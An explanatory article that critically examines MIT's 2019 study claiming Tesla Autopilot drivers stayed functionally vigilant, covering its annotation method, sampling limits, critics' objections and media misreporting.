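# MIT's 2019 finding that Tesla Autopilot users stay vigilant, and its critics

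## What did the MIT team claim in 2019, and why was it disputed?

Tesla Autopilot, introduced in 2015, is a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The driver has to watch the road and take over whenever the system cannot handle a situation. In April 2019, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper on how well drivers do this. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who studies how people interact with automated machines, led the work. The group had recorded drivers in 21 Teslas on video and examined about 8,700 difficult moments around a "disengagement", the point at which Autopilot stops controlling the car. The researchers judged that the driver had responded in time in every one.

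*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* had two main results. Drivers chose to use Autopilot for a large share of their miles (34.8% in this data), and they did not appear to over-trust it so much that their "functional vigilance" degraded significantly. Edward Niedermeyer, a motoring journalist and one of the paper's sharpest critics, quoted its definition of that term in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. The definition covers the driver's ability to detect critical signals and to judge when to drive and when to supervise the automation. A driver who switches Autopilot off before a construction zone, knowing that the system handles such places badly, shows the second ability, which is different from watching the road without a lapse.

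The argument was about the second result. Few people disputed the first, which was not new. USA Today had reported an early figure from the same research in May 2018, in an article that Consumer Watchdog reposted. It said that 34 volunteer owners, sharing 22 cars, used Autopilot for 36% of their miles.

### What Autopilot asked of its drivers

Engineers class Autopilot as partial automation, or Level 2 on the scale set by the standards body SAE International. The car steers and controls its speed at the same time. According to *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (2018), the driver must monitor the surroundings continuously and be ready to take control immediately. The driver therefore has to stay as attentive as in an ordinary car while having less to do.

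Two generations of Autopilot were on the road between 2016 and 2018. Tesla began building the first generation of hardware into its cars around October 2014 and enabled Autopilot a year later. The second went into production around October 2016 and came into use in January 2017, according to Fridman in CleanTechnica's *Lex Fridman’s Tesla Autopilot Mileage Statistics & Charts* (2019). Neither generation could drive through a city unaided. As late as April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told Fridman in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* that his own development version could stop and go at traffic lights. He also said Tesla had only just released automatic lane changes without the driver's confirmation.

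Tesla set few limits on where drivers could turn on Autopilot. In the same interview, Fridman said they could use it "basically anywhere", while a Cadillac system worked only on particular well-mapped highways. One person who claimed to have driven in the study commented on Rei's *MIT Study*, a story on the technology forum Slashdot. The commenter said they generally turned Autopilot on whenever the lane had paint on both sides, and had learned to watch for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

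Tesla said that Autopilot frequently checked for hands on the wheel and gave visual and audible alerts when it detected none, as reported in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*. The check was crude. It relied on pressure at the steering wheel, so a driver with one hand resting on the wheel and a phone in the other could satisfy it.

### Why researchers expected attention to fail

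In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked British radar operators to watch a modified clock for two hours. Its hand moved in even steps but occasionally made a double jump, which the operators had to report. Their accuracy fell sharply after about 30 minutes. More recent versions of the experiment have found similar declines after only 15 minutes, according to Scientific American. Researchers use the term "vigilance decrement" for this tendency to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer one watches for them. It affects even careful operators, because sustained watching is tiring.

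Automation complacency is a separate failure from the vigilance decrement. People who trust an automated system monitor it less and turn their attention elsewhere. An article in The Conversation explains the danger of this over-reliance as a loss of situational awareness, which leaves a person less able to take back manual control when something goes wrong. The distinction matters when testing either idea in a car, because a vigilance decrement should show up within a single long drive, whereas complacency could take months of uneventful driving to develop. A driver could also show one without the other.

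Aviation had decades of experience with automation by 2019, and it was widely accepted that people are poor at monitoring it. That view is still common, and *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) includes vigilance among the lessons from the cockpit for designers of other automated tools. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, told Scientific American that pilots had trouble following along with their automation, and that a system that is "doing great" is very tiring to watch. He thought the problem was harder in cars, because a pilot eight miles up usually has minutes to retake control and a driver has one second.

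Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, failed to recognise a tractor-trailer turning in front of it and he did not brake either. According to Niedermeyer, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, singled out two features of Autopilot's design in that case: Tesla had set no hard limits on the roads where the system would run, and had fitted no proper system for monitoring the driver.

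None of this established how ordinary owners behave on their own commutes. Mackworth's operators had one dull task, could not switch it off, and had nothing at stake if they missed a jump. A driver can turn Autopilot off, and their own safety depends on staying alert. The MIT group therefore used a naturalistic driving study, in which people drive their own cars as usual, with instruments fitted and no experimenter present. The 2019 data came from the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study (MIT-AVT), in which cameras filmed the driver and the road ahead, and the researchers synchronised the video with data from the car. *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, had already presented initial data from a naturalistic study of Tesla drivers.

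The method is realistic but gives researchers less control. Drivers decide when to use Autopilot, so the researchers cannot compare the same driver on the same road with and without it. They also cannot safely stage an emergency to see who notices, so they can study only the hazards drivers happen to meet. And they have to infer attention from recorded behaviour.

Drivers responded in time in every case. In a passage that Business Insider quoted, the authors called the results "surprising" because they "do not align with the prediction of prior literature". They suggested that drivers stayed alert because they had learned an imperfect system's limits, partly by using it where it was not designed to work.

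### What others made of it

The MIT team's claim was narrower than the version that spread. Their abstract refers to "drivers in this dataset", and, as Business Insider reported, they stressed that the findings do not extend to all Autopilot users or to other systems. They cited the small sample, the subjective judging of responses, and the lack of any record of dangerous situations in which Autopilot stayed on. They also proposed adding systems that monitor both the human and the automation, which suggests they did not think they had shown that drivers need no monitoring. Their summary was less careful. It states the second main result as being about "drivers", without qualification, and a reader who saw only that sentence could fairly have taken it to cover Autopilot users in general.

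Musk quoted a line from the abstract on Twitter. Niedermeyer complained that he did so "extremely selectively", presenting the paper as evidence of Autopilot's safety and leaving out the authors' warnings against sweeping conclusions. The complaint looks right, because Musk's use of the paper extends results from 21 cars to the whole fleet and treats timely responses as evidence of safety. The second step is the bigger one, since the dataset contained no crashes and so could not show whether Autopilot made them more or less likely. But Musk had earlier said, in remarks The Drive quotes at length, that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users and that the trouble is "more one of complacency". If he was right, good results from a set of recorded drives would be weak reassurance about serious accidents.

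The news site Teslarati accidentally overstated the study's data by a factor of about 3,000. Its article *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot* said the data came from the more than 1 billion miles that Tesla owners had driven since 2015, about 35% of them with Autopilot. This confused Tesla's whole fleet with the study's cars, which had covered 323,384 miles, a figure that Rei reported correctly. Autopilot also accounted for a smaller share of the fleet's miles than of the study's. Later in 2019 Fridman estimated that Teslas had driven almost 16.8 billion miles in all, 1.88 billion of them (about 11%) on Autopilot, according to CleanTechnica, though the fleet total includes cars that never had Autopilot.

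Rei reported the mileage correctly and noted that most of the miles came from older hardware and software, but still called the results "conclusive". Business Insider published the most measured of these reports. It said the study did not settle questions about Autopilot's safety, and described the results as encouraging for Tesla.

Critics, too, overstated the claim. *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, the notes to an Autonocast podcast episode of 18 April 2019 that Niedermeyer recorded with two co-hosts, described the finding as one that "bucks all the existing research". According to the notes, the paper suggested that Autopilot users avoid the complacency and distraction that typically come with monitoring partial automation. The paper makes no such general claim about distraction. The researchers counted how often drivers responded in time around disengagements, and a driver can be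 distracted for much of a trip and still respond in time.

Niedermeyer's article in The Drive is the fullest statement of the case against the paper. He granted that the data were relevant to an important question, that the authors had been "very much upfront" about some limitations, and that Musk's selective quoting was not their fault. His main objection to the evidence was about who had volunteered for the study. He also argued that the authors had passed over the findings of the NTSB, which had treated the freedom to use Autopilot almost anywhere as a contributor to Brown's death. The MIT paper presented the same freedom as helping drivers learn the system's limits and so stay vigilant. Both could be true. Exploring a system's weak spots may teach most drivers caution but kill a few, and a sample without crashes would contain only the drivers who had learned. But the authors did not test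 the NTSB's conclusion, and Niedermeyer was right that their paper gives no grounds for setting it aside.

Niedermeyer's evidence about motive was weaker. He inferred a wish to please Tesla from the programme's stated aim, which was to understand how driving with AI can be "safe and enjoyable", and from Fridman's conduct on Twitter. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him there after an earlier criticism, that this had affected his view of the work, and that he had given Fridman no space in the article to respond. He offered to publish any reply.

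### Peer review and the missing reply

Anima Anandkumar, then a director of research at the chipmaker NVIDIA, suggested that Fridman submit the work for peer review. According to Niedermeyer, Fridman blocked her on Twitter for it. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the study "deeply flawed".

The group released the paper on MIT's website without peer review, and no journal or conference version appears to have followed. The paper later disappeared from the site, but its removal is not a retraction or evidence for or against the findings. The lack of peer review matters more because the results depend heavily on human judgement about video clips. Before the paper made headlines, reviewers could have asked how often the annotators disagreed at first, or how the result changed under a stricter rule.

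Neither Fridman nor his co-authors seem to have answered the objections point by point. The closest thing to a reply came on 12 April 2019, when Fridman published his interview with Musk, which Tesla had offered him. He said that he kept full control over the questions and what he released, that Tesla had never funded his research, and that he had never owned a Tesla or Tesla stock. His statements addressed the suspicion of financial interest but not the criticisms of the method.

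Fridman described the result more modestly than the coverage had. He said it was about "the data that we've collected", acknowledged that it went against what many would predict from the literature, and called the sample "just a small subset". He then put one of the criticisms to Musk, that a small minority of drivers might lose vigilance with Autopilot even if most did not. Musk, who had cited the paper as good news about drivers' attention, replied that the question would soon be moot. He said the system was improving so fast that he would be shocked if human intervention did not make driving less safe by the following year at the latest. (In 2026 Tesla still sells its most capable customer system as one that a driver must supervise.) Fridman disagreed in the introduction to the podcast, where he said that camera-based monitoring of drivers would probably help in both the short and the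 long term.

Critics raise four objections to the study itself. The annotators' labels may not be sound. The moments when Autopilot switched off may not reveal the hazards that drivers missed. The sample of 21 volunteers' cars may not represent Autopilot users in general. Finally, a result from the imperfect Autopilot of those years may not hold under other conditions of use.

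## How did the study measure functional vigilance, and how firm are its labels?

Functional vigilance, as quoted in The Drive, combines the ability to detect "critical signals" with an "implicit ability of the driver to self-regulate when and where to switch" from driving by hand to supervising the automation. In vigilance research, a critical signal is a rare event that an observer has to detect, such as the double jump of the clock hand in Mackworth's test. On a road, it might be a line of cones or a pair of brake lights.

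The study inferred both abilities from video of drivers taking over from Autopilot. People watched the clips and judged whether each takeover had come in time. The claim that no driver responded late therefore depends on those judgements and the rules the annotators followed. The public record of those rules is incomplete. The paper is no longer on MIT's website, so only the abstract and the passages copied by journalists and forum members remain, and these don't describe several steps.

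### From recorded miles to labelled clips

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes the recording system. Each car had cameras filming the driver's face, the road and the cabin, and some had another filming the instrument cluster. The equipment also logged the car's GPS position, its motion and the messages on its internal data network. The whole programme included 29 vehicles of several makes, 23 of them Teslas.

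The Autopilot paper used 21 Teslas. According to long extracts that a sceptical member of the Tesla Motors Club forum posted in a thread called *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*, 16 had the first generation of Autopilot hardware and five had the second. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 112,427 of them on Autopilot. Drivers used Autopilot in 26,638 separate epochs, which averaged about 4.2 miles each.

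The team then discarded disengagements that were hard to annotate accurately, including all those after dark. It identified these by calculating from the date and the car's location whether the sun was below the horizon. That left 18,928 disengagements. If each epoch of use ended in one disengagement, the filter removed about 7,700, or 29%. Darkness probably accounts for most of these. The paper reports one tricky disengagement per 9.2 daytime miles on Autopilot, which implies about 80,000 daytime miles, or 71% of the Autopilot total. This matches the 71% of disengagements that were kept.

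The study reasonably dropped the night clips, because annotators could only guess at how to label them. The finding about timely responses therefore covers only daytime driving, whereas the share of miles driven on Autopilot includes the night. The labelled data leave out late-night driving, when tiredness is most likely to dull drivers' attention.

Annotators next sorted the 18,928 disengagements by whether the scene was challenging. They labelled 8,729 (46%) "tricky situations", and the study did not analyse the other 10,199 further. Teslarati missed this step and said drivers had taken over in challenging situations all 18,928 times, more than double the annotators' count.

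In the Autopilot study, people labelled short clips around an event, which was an older approach than the one the programme had planned. Earlier naturalistic studies had found crashes and near-crashes by looking for sudden braking, then had people annotate the few seconds around each one. Fridman and colleagues called this kind of manual annotation "no longer sufficient" for understanding how people behave with automation, because it left nearly all of the driving unexamined. They wanted algorithms to process whole trips, including where the driver was looking from moment to moment. They also said that manual annotation remained valuable, so the Autopilot paper does not contradict them.

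### The response labels and their shares

For each tricky situation, the annotators compared the driver's response with the critical signal and categorized it. Rei listed the categories and their shares. The counts for "timely" and "other" below are approximations based on those shares.

| Label | What the driver did | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Took over before the difficulty developed | 90.6% | 7,869 |
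| Timely | Reacted quickly once the difficulty had appeared | 4.5% | about 390 |
| Other | Rei's summary gives no definition | 4.9% | about 425 |
| Late or missed | Reacted too slowly or did not notice | 0% | 0 |

These shares are of 8,682 tricky situations, whereas the abstract counts 8,729. The difference of 47 turns up in MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot*. The article gives three numbers: 7,869 early reactions, 813 rapid corrections by drivers and 47 corrections by the vehicle. The first two add up to 8,682, and all three add up to 8,729. The percentages point the same way, since 7,869 is 90.6% of 8,682 but only 90.1% of 8,729. (The article's wording is loose. It calls the 7,869 reactions "drivers", and it treats the 47 as part of the 813, which would leave the larger total unexplained.)

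The 47 were most likely disengagements that the car initiated. *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, May 2018), a USA Today report on the same programme, said that the car had initiated 0.5% of nearly 20,000 disengagements. Forty-seven is also 0.5% of 8,729.

So the two totals do not conflict, but the 47 clips matter more than their number suggests. Autopilot seems to have given up control in these clips at a moment the driver had not picked, whereas the driver chose when to take over in nearly every other clip. That makes the 47 much closer to laboratory takeover tests. The abstract says that the annotators judged the driver functionally vigilant in all cases, so these drivers presumably passed too, but the published shares don't show how quickly they responded.

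The table also shows that few of the 8,700 timely responses are evidence of how fast a driver can react. In about nine-tenths of them, the driver acted before there was anything to react to. Only about 390 clips have a label that means a quick reaction to a difficulty already under way.

### One lane closure, from clip to label

An invented example shows how many decisions go into one label. A driver is traveling in the right lane of a highway at 65 miles per hour with Autopilot on. Half a mile before some roadworks, a sign warns that the right lane is closed. Ten seconds before the first cone, the driver takes the wheel and moves left, and Autopilot disengages.

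The clip passes the filter because the sun is up. On the same drive in December, the sun would have set and the team would have discarded the clip.

An annotator then has to decide whether the situation was tricky. Because the driver avoided the cones, the annotator has to imagine what Autopilot would have done. Construction zones were a known weakness of the system, so "tricky" is a fair answer here.

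The annotator must next decide when the critical signal appeared. The signal could be the warning sign, the first visible cone, or the point at which the car would have had to start steering away. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers half a mile in about 28 seconds. If the signal was the sign, the driver took about 18 seconds to respond, which is late under almost any time limit. If it was the point at which the car had to change course, the driver acted several seconds early, and the response was anticipatory. An annotator would very likely choose the second reading, which is sensible because a driver doesn't need to take the wheel on seeing a distant sign.

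A second annotator also reviews the timing, and if the two differ, they continue until they agree. The clip then becomes one of the 7,869.

Suppose the driver had instead been reading a phone for the previous two miles, looked up by luck, and took over at the same place. Judged by the timing of the takeover, the clip would get the same label. According to the abstract, the annotators judged "the temporal characteristics" of the response, and a driver can take over in good time after a long spell of not watching. So although the label records fairly well when the driver acted, it is a poor measure of how closely the driver had been watching until then.

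### What counted as tricky

The sources describe tricky situations broadly. MobileSyrup's examples are curved roads, other cars and being too close to a lane wall. Niedermeyer describes them as situations that could in theory end in a crash, which includes much of highway driving. Nearly half of the daytime disengagements that the team kept also received this label. Many of the 8,729 disengagements labeled tricky were probably routine moments on an ordinary commute.

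If the annotators called easy scenes tricky, they inflated the total and probably the share of anticipatory responses, but they could not have hidden a late response. If there were no late responses among all 8,729 situations, there were none among the hardest thousand. The opposite error matters more. Suppose a driver reacted slowly to a car drifting over the lane line, nothing came of it, and an annotator decided that the scene had not been challenging. That clip would have joined the 10,199, and the abstract describes no check of timing for those.

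According to the abstract, several people annotated the tricky situations until they agreed on whether the response was timely. The abstract doesn't say whether several people also made the earlier decision about which situations were tricky. If only one person made that decision for each clip, the fewest people worked on the step where a late response could most easily be left out.

The annotators also knew how every clip ended. They saw the driver take over (or, in a few cases, the car hand over control) and looked for the circumstances around that moment. Someone who knows that a driver intervened can usually find a reason in the scene and will tend to see the intervention as well judged. There were no clips of hazards that the driver missed and Autopilot happened to get through.

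### When the clock started

According to Business Insider, the researchers called a response late if the driver took more than one second to react to a potentially dangerous situation. That seems strict compared with the 2.5 seconds that American highway engineers allow for a driver to notice an obstacle and brake when they design stopping distances, though their figure is deliberately generous. Casner, the NASA psychologist, also spoke of a driver having one second to retake control, but neither he nor Business Insider explains why the study should have used the same figure.

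A one-second limit means little without a fixed starting point. In Mackworth's experiment the clock hand jumped at a known instant, but on a highway the annotator had to choose the starting point. That choice could easily vary by several seconds, as it does in the lane closure. A later start makes slow responses count as timely and timely ones count as anticipatory, so the one-second rule could be more lenient in practice than it appears.

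The results give some reason to suspect this. In about 390 cases, drivers responded after the difficulty had appeared, and they always did so within the one-second limit. People surprised on the road often need more than a second, so this perfect record would be remarkable if the annotators timed responses from when the hazard came into view. It would be much less remarkable if they started timing when the danger became pressing, or if they counted a hand moving towards the wheel as the response. Either choice would be defensible, but each would support a weaker claim than the one-second rule seems to support.

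The study could have used its recordings to time responses more reliably. One annotator could have marked the time of the signal using only road-camera video that was cut before the takeover. The car's data could then have shown when the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake. The difference between the two times would be a reaction time that did not depend on anyone's impression of whether the driver had done well, and the paper could have reported the full distribution of these times. The number of responses that took between 0.8 and one second would have been more informative than the number that took longer.

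The "other" category raises a smaller doubt of the same kind. It holds 425 of the 813 responses that were not anticipatory, and "timely" holds the rest. "Other" may include harmless oddities, such as a driver knocking Autopilot off by accident. It may also include clips in which nobody could tell what the driver had responded to. The abstract's statement that drivers were vigilant "in all cases" implies that the authors counted these clips as successes. If every one was really a failure, which is very unlikely, the failure rate would be 4.9%. The true rate on this count is between zero and 4.9%, probably near zero, but a rate of exactly zero can't be justified without a definition of "other".

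### Foresight or habit

Most of the result depends on the anticipatory label, and an early takeover has at least two possible explanations. The driver may have seen something ahead and understood that Autopilot would handle it badly, or may always take over at that spot.

The Slashdot commenter who claimed to have driven in the study gives examples that could be either. They wrote that Autopilot handled the crest of a rise poorly, which "accounts for a lot of the disconnects", and that they could recognise their drive to work in the study's animation of the trips. A driver who meets the same crest every morning learns to take the wheel there, and could do it while thinking about something else. The commenter also wrote that Autopilot "used to be bad" at following the right paint into the exit, so a driver who wanted to leave the highway had good reason to take over whether or not anything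 was happening on the road.

Drivers also switch Autopilot off for reasons that have little to do with danger. Della Cava mentions planned manoeuvres as well as complex road scenarios as reasons. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom described taking over because Autopilot braked harshly or was following a slower vehicle, because of the time or length of the trip, or without knowing why. If such a takeover happened on a curve or in traffic, an annotator could easily have labelled it an anticipatory response to a tricky situation.

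A driver who always takes over before a bad exit knows when and where to stop using Autopilot. That is the second half of the study's definition of functional vigilance, so counting the takeover as vigilance fits the definition. Such knowledge probably prevents some crashes. Readers go wrong, however, if they treat the 90.6% as evidence for the first half, detecting critical signals, because habit helps with an exit that is in the same place every day but not with a mattress in the road.

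The team could have used the GPS record to separate habit from response. A takeover was a habit if the driver took over at the same point on forty mornings, with or without traffic or roadworks there, and a response if the driver did so only on days when something was in the way. The team could also have reported separately on hazards that a driver could not have learned in advance, such as debris, a stopped car or the first day of a lane closure. A high share of early takeovers for those hazards would have been much stronger evidence that drivers were watching the road. The published results group all 7,869 early takeovers together.

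### Agreeing on a label and measuring agreement

According to the abstract, people annotated the tricky situations "until an agreement was reached". This is a sensible way to produce labels, because a second viewer catches slips and discussion can settle what happened in a confusing clip. But it guarantees complete agreement at the end, however much the annotators differed at the start. To judge whether another group would have produced the same labels, readers need to know how often the annotators agreed while working independently. Neither the abstract nor the long extracts on the forum include that figure.

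A simple percentage of agreement would not have been enough, because one label was so common. Suppose two annotators paid no attention to the clips and handed out labels at random in the study's final proportions. They would agree on

0.906² + 0.045² + 0.049² ≈ 0.825,

or about 82.5% of the clips, by luck alone. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

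Here p_o is the share of clips on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the MIT annotators had independently agreed on 90% of the clips, kappa would have been (0.90 − 0.825) / (1 − 0.825), or about 0.43, which most researchers would call moderate. Their actual kappa may have been much higher.

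Even a good kappa wouldn't show what happened to clips that someone first called late, which is the most important question here. If one annotator in each pair had initially marked a few responses late, 50 in all, and had then deferred to the other each time, the final count would still be zero, as published. A table of the first-round labels would show the 50 disputed clips, and readers could have asked to see them. Disputed labels matter especially when the reported count is zero, because changing even one to late would change the headline result. If the paper had reported 300 late responses, a few dozen disputed clips would hardly have changed the conclusion.

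The procedure would give the same published result whether no annotator ever marked a response late or some did and the others talked them out of it. This doesn't suggest that the second happened.

### What the authors conceded

The authors were open about much of this. The extracts in *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)* include their list of five limits on the findings:

1. The findings cannot directly show how safe Autopilot is, because an analysis of risk based on crashes would need far more data.
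2. They may not apply to drivers or versions of Autopilot outside the dataset.
3. They leave out challenging scenarios that did not lead to a disengagement.
4. They depend on human annotation of critical signals.
5. They do not imply that systems for managing drivers' attention would bring no great benefit.

The fourth bears on the labels. The abstract likewise says that the result came from "subjective annotation" of the timing of responses. According to The Drive, the researchers also acknowledged problems with the labelling of tricky situations and with how they measured functional vigilance.

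The researchers deserve credit for these admissions, but knowing that a label is subjective is not enough to judge how far to trust it. Subjective labels can be very reliable. Doctors make subjective judgements when they read X-rays, and researchers test those judgements by having several doctors read the same X-rays independently. The paper also described its approach as "objective, data-driven", in a line that The Drive quoted. That description fits the mileage and the times at which Autopilot went on and off, but not the central result, which needed a person to decide what the critical signal was.

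Niedermeyer criticised other aspects of the paper harshly, but he accepted that human labellers could assess the relative risk of road conditions "more or less accurately". He blamed the study's faults partly on too much reliance on machine learning. That criticism seems misplaced for the finding he was attacking, because people made the judgements behind it. He would have had a stronger case if he had asked how they made those judgements.

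### No score for manual driving

All 18,928 annotated clips came from the end of a stretch of Autopilot use. The study's second main result, that functional vigilance had not degraded significantly, requires a comparison with how the same people respond to lane closures and drifting cars when they drive themselves. These drivers covered 210,957 miles without Autopilot, but nothing in the abstract or the forum's extracts suggests that anyone scored their responses on those miles.

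A comparison with manual driving would have been difficult. Manual driving has no disengagements, so the team would have had to choose clips another way, for example by finding places where drivers braked or changed lanes for an obstacle, and the roads would not have matched well. Even a rough comparison would have been useful, though, because it would have tested the annotators as well as the drivers. Ordinary drivers sometimes respond late, so if the annotators had marked some late responses in several thousand manual clips, readers could have trusted them to recognise lateness on Autopilot. Finding none would probably have meant that their standard was too easy to meet.

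The researchers could have tested the labels more easily by mixing in clips of known failures. The earlier naturalistic studies had collected crashes and near-crashes, and some of those must include drivers who reacted too late. An annotator who did not know which clips had been added should have identified the late reactions.

Outsiders could still do some of this work if MIT kept the video and the drivers consented to sharing it. The Slashdot commenter had signed a release allowing clips of their disengagements to appear with the paper. A second team could start with 860 of the 8,729 clips: the 813 responses that were not anticipatory and the 47 corrections by the car. Any late response that the annotators wrongly decided was not late is most likely to be among them.

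## Can Autopilot disengagements reveal the hazards drivers missed?

Rechecking all 8,729 labels would not reveal the hazards that never became clips. The MIT group found its clips by looking for disengagements, nearly all of which drivers initiated, so it selected its cases largely by the response it was trying to measure. A driver who has not noticed a stopped car ahead has no reason to switch Autopilot off. If Autopilot then brakes for the car, the drive continues, and the recording contains a missed hazard that no annotator watches. Such a hazard could enter the sample only if Autopilot gave up control, the driver noticed late, or the car crashed.

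The paper lists this gap among its limits. It is a harder problem than the small sample, because a million more disengagements collected the same way would have left out the same kind of event.

### Who switches Autopilot off

The gap would matter less if Autopilot had often disengaged automatically. A driver who does not choose when to take over can be unprepared, so a large number of automatic disengagements would have been a fair test of attention. But della Cava reported that they made up only 0.5% of the total, which is about 100 of the nearly 20,000 disengagements.

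That figure is poorly documented. Della Cava was covering initial results that MIT researchers had shared the day before at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab addressed the New England Motor Press Association. No MIT paper appears to repeat the number, and the newspaper did not explain how the team distinguished the car's disengagements from the driver's. But the figure fits the 47 corrections by the vehicle, so it is probably about right.

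Cadillac's Super Cruise, also studied in the MIT-AVT programme, handed back control far more often than Autopilot. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. The system started 265 disengagements in 5,514 miles, or one every 21 miles. Autopilot started about 100 in roughly 80,000 daytime miles, or one every 800 miles. These rates are weak evidence of which system was better, since Super Cruise runs only on mapped highways and hands back control when it reaches, for example, a construction zone. But per mile, the Cadillac recordings contained about 40 times as many handovers that the driver had not chosen.

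People supervising a machine normally start most disengagements. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) reports that humans started 86% of disengagements, on average, in self-driving cars that companies tested in California in 2022 and 2023. Some of those test drivers took over as a precaution. They were doing a different job from Autopilot users, with a different kind of system, but their figure is a reason not to read much into a high share of driver-started disengagements, since either cautious drivers or a system that fails to recognise its own mistakes can produce one.

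Della Cava took the 0.5% as a sign that the MIT volunteers were not abusing Autopilot, because abuse would have set off warnings. This reasoning has some merit, since drivers who kept ignoring the warnings would eventually have lost the use of the system, and that seems to have happened rarely. But drivers could avoid the warnings by resting a hand on the wheel, no matter where they were looking.

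Autopilot also did not reliably hand back control when it went wrong. David Aylor, who managed active-safety testing at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, drove many miles in a Model S on Autopilot. It lost track of lane markings, started to drift, and crossed lines without warning him to take over, according to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018). If Aylor had been looking elsewhere and the car had wandered back into its lane, there would have been no disengagement.

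The few disengagements that the car started also had varied causes. Some Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* said Autopilot had switched off because they were not monitoring it. Others said it had switched off while they were supervising it properly, or for no reason they could identify. So even the 47 clips cannot be treated as a count of missed hazards.

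### An invented driver who misses one hazard in ten

A sample of takeovers can leave out many of the hazards a driver missed. As an invented example, suppose a driver meets 1,000 hazards with Autopilot on, notices 900 and misses 100.

| What happens | Number of hazards | In the sample of takeovers? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is watching and takes over in time | 600 | Yes |
| Driver is watching, leaves Autopilot on, and it copes | 300 | No |
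| Driver misses the hazard and Autopilot copes | 98 | No |
| Driver misses the hazard and takes over late | 1 | Yes |
| Driver misses the hazard and the car crashes with no takeover | 1 | No |

Of the 601 takeovers in the sample, 600 were timely, a score of 99.8% for a driver who watched only 90% of the hazards. (In practice a crash would probably end the stretch of Autopilot use and so reach the annotators, making the score 600 out of 602, or 99.7%.) The sample also leaves out 300 hazards that the driver supervised well without touching anything, so not every omission raises the driver's score.

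The general relationship is

timely share = wa / (wa + mb)

where w is the share of hazards the driver watches and m is the share the driver misses, so that w + m = 1. The driver takes over at a share a of the watched hazards, and a share b of the missed ones ends in a late takeover. In the example a is two-thirds and b is 1%. Because b is so small, the timely share barely responds to m. A driver who missed half of all hazards would still score 98.5%.

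However, the example does not reproduce the MIT result. One late takeover in every 601 would have meant 14 or 15 among the study's 8,729 tricky situations, but the annotators found none. Finding none among that many takeovers does give some information about missed hazards, but how much depends on b, which nobody measured.

If the drivers' habits led to three late takeovers on average, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Using three as the upper limit and keeping *a* at two-thirds gives a rough estimate of the largest share of hazards the drivers could plausibly have missed.

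| Missed hazards that end in a late takeover | Largest plausible share of hazards missed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 70% |

These limits are too tight because the calculation treats the clips as independent, although they came from only 21 cars. It also assumes that the annotators would have recognised every late takeover, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section.

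The most accurate row probably depends on the hazard. The annotators labeled many ordinary curves and nearby cars tricky. Autopilot usually handled those, so drivers could have missed a great many without a late takeover. Autopilot was bad at handling stopped vehicles in the lane, so a driver who missed one would often have grabbed the wheel late. Finding no late takeovers is therefore more reassuring for stopped vehicles, and it would be more reassuring still if the paper had reported how many of the 8,729 cases involved them.

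When these drivers took over from Autopilot in daylight, they did so in time, as far as the annotators could tell. If they had routinely waited until Autopilot was in trouble before taking over, some of those late takeovers should have shown up. It is still unclear how often they looked away while Autopilot was driving without trouble.

Vigilance researchers want to know the detection rate, which is the number of signals a person detects divided by the number that occurred. Mackworth could calculate it because he knew every time his clock hand had jumped. The MIT group counted only the signals that drivers had acted on, so it could not calculate a detection rate, however good the labels were.

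### Finding hazards without waiting for the driver

One remedy is to sample Autopilot driving at random. Before the MIT paper came out, Russell, Blanco and colleagues had done this for partial automation in general in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018). They lent ten cars of five models, including the Tesla Model S, to 120 drivers around Washington, DC, for four weeks each. They then drew 15-second clips at random from the continuous recordings: 1,295 with steering and speed control both on, 1,083 with one of the two on, and 1,052 with neither on although both were available.

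Clips chosen this way can show a driver reading a message while nothing happens, which a sample of disengagements will usually leave out. They also allow a comparison with manual driving, which the MIT paper lacked. Drivers were doing something besides driving in about 60% of the clips with both features on and 66% of those with neither. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for traffic, weather and the type of driver.

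Russell and colleagues also looked for crashes and near-crashes without relying on disengagements. Software searched the recordings for hard braking, lane departures and sharp turning, and trained staff checked the video. They found 13 crashes and near-crashes in 70,340 miles with both features on, including one low-speed collision with a toll gate. With neither feature on, at speeds above 40 mph, there were seven in 42,431 miles. With so few events, the rates of 0.18 and 0.16 per 1,000 miles are not meaningfully different. The rates can be compared because the miles are known, but a driver may look away often without having a near-crash.

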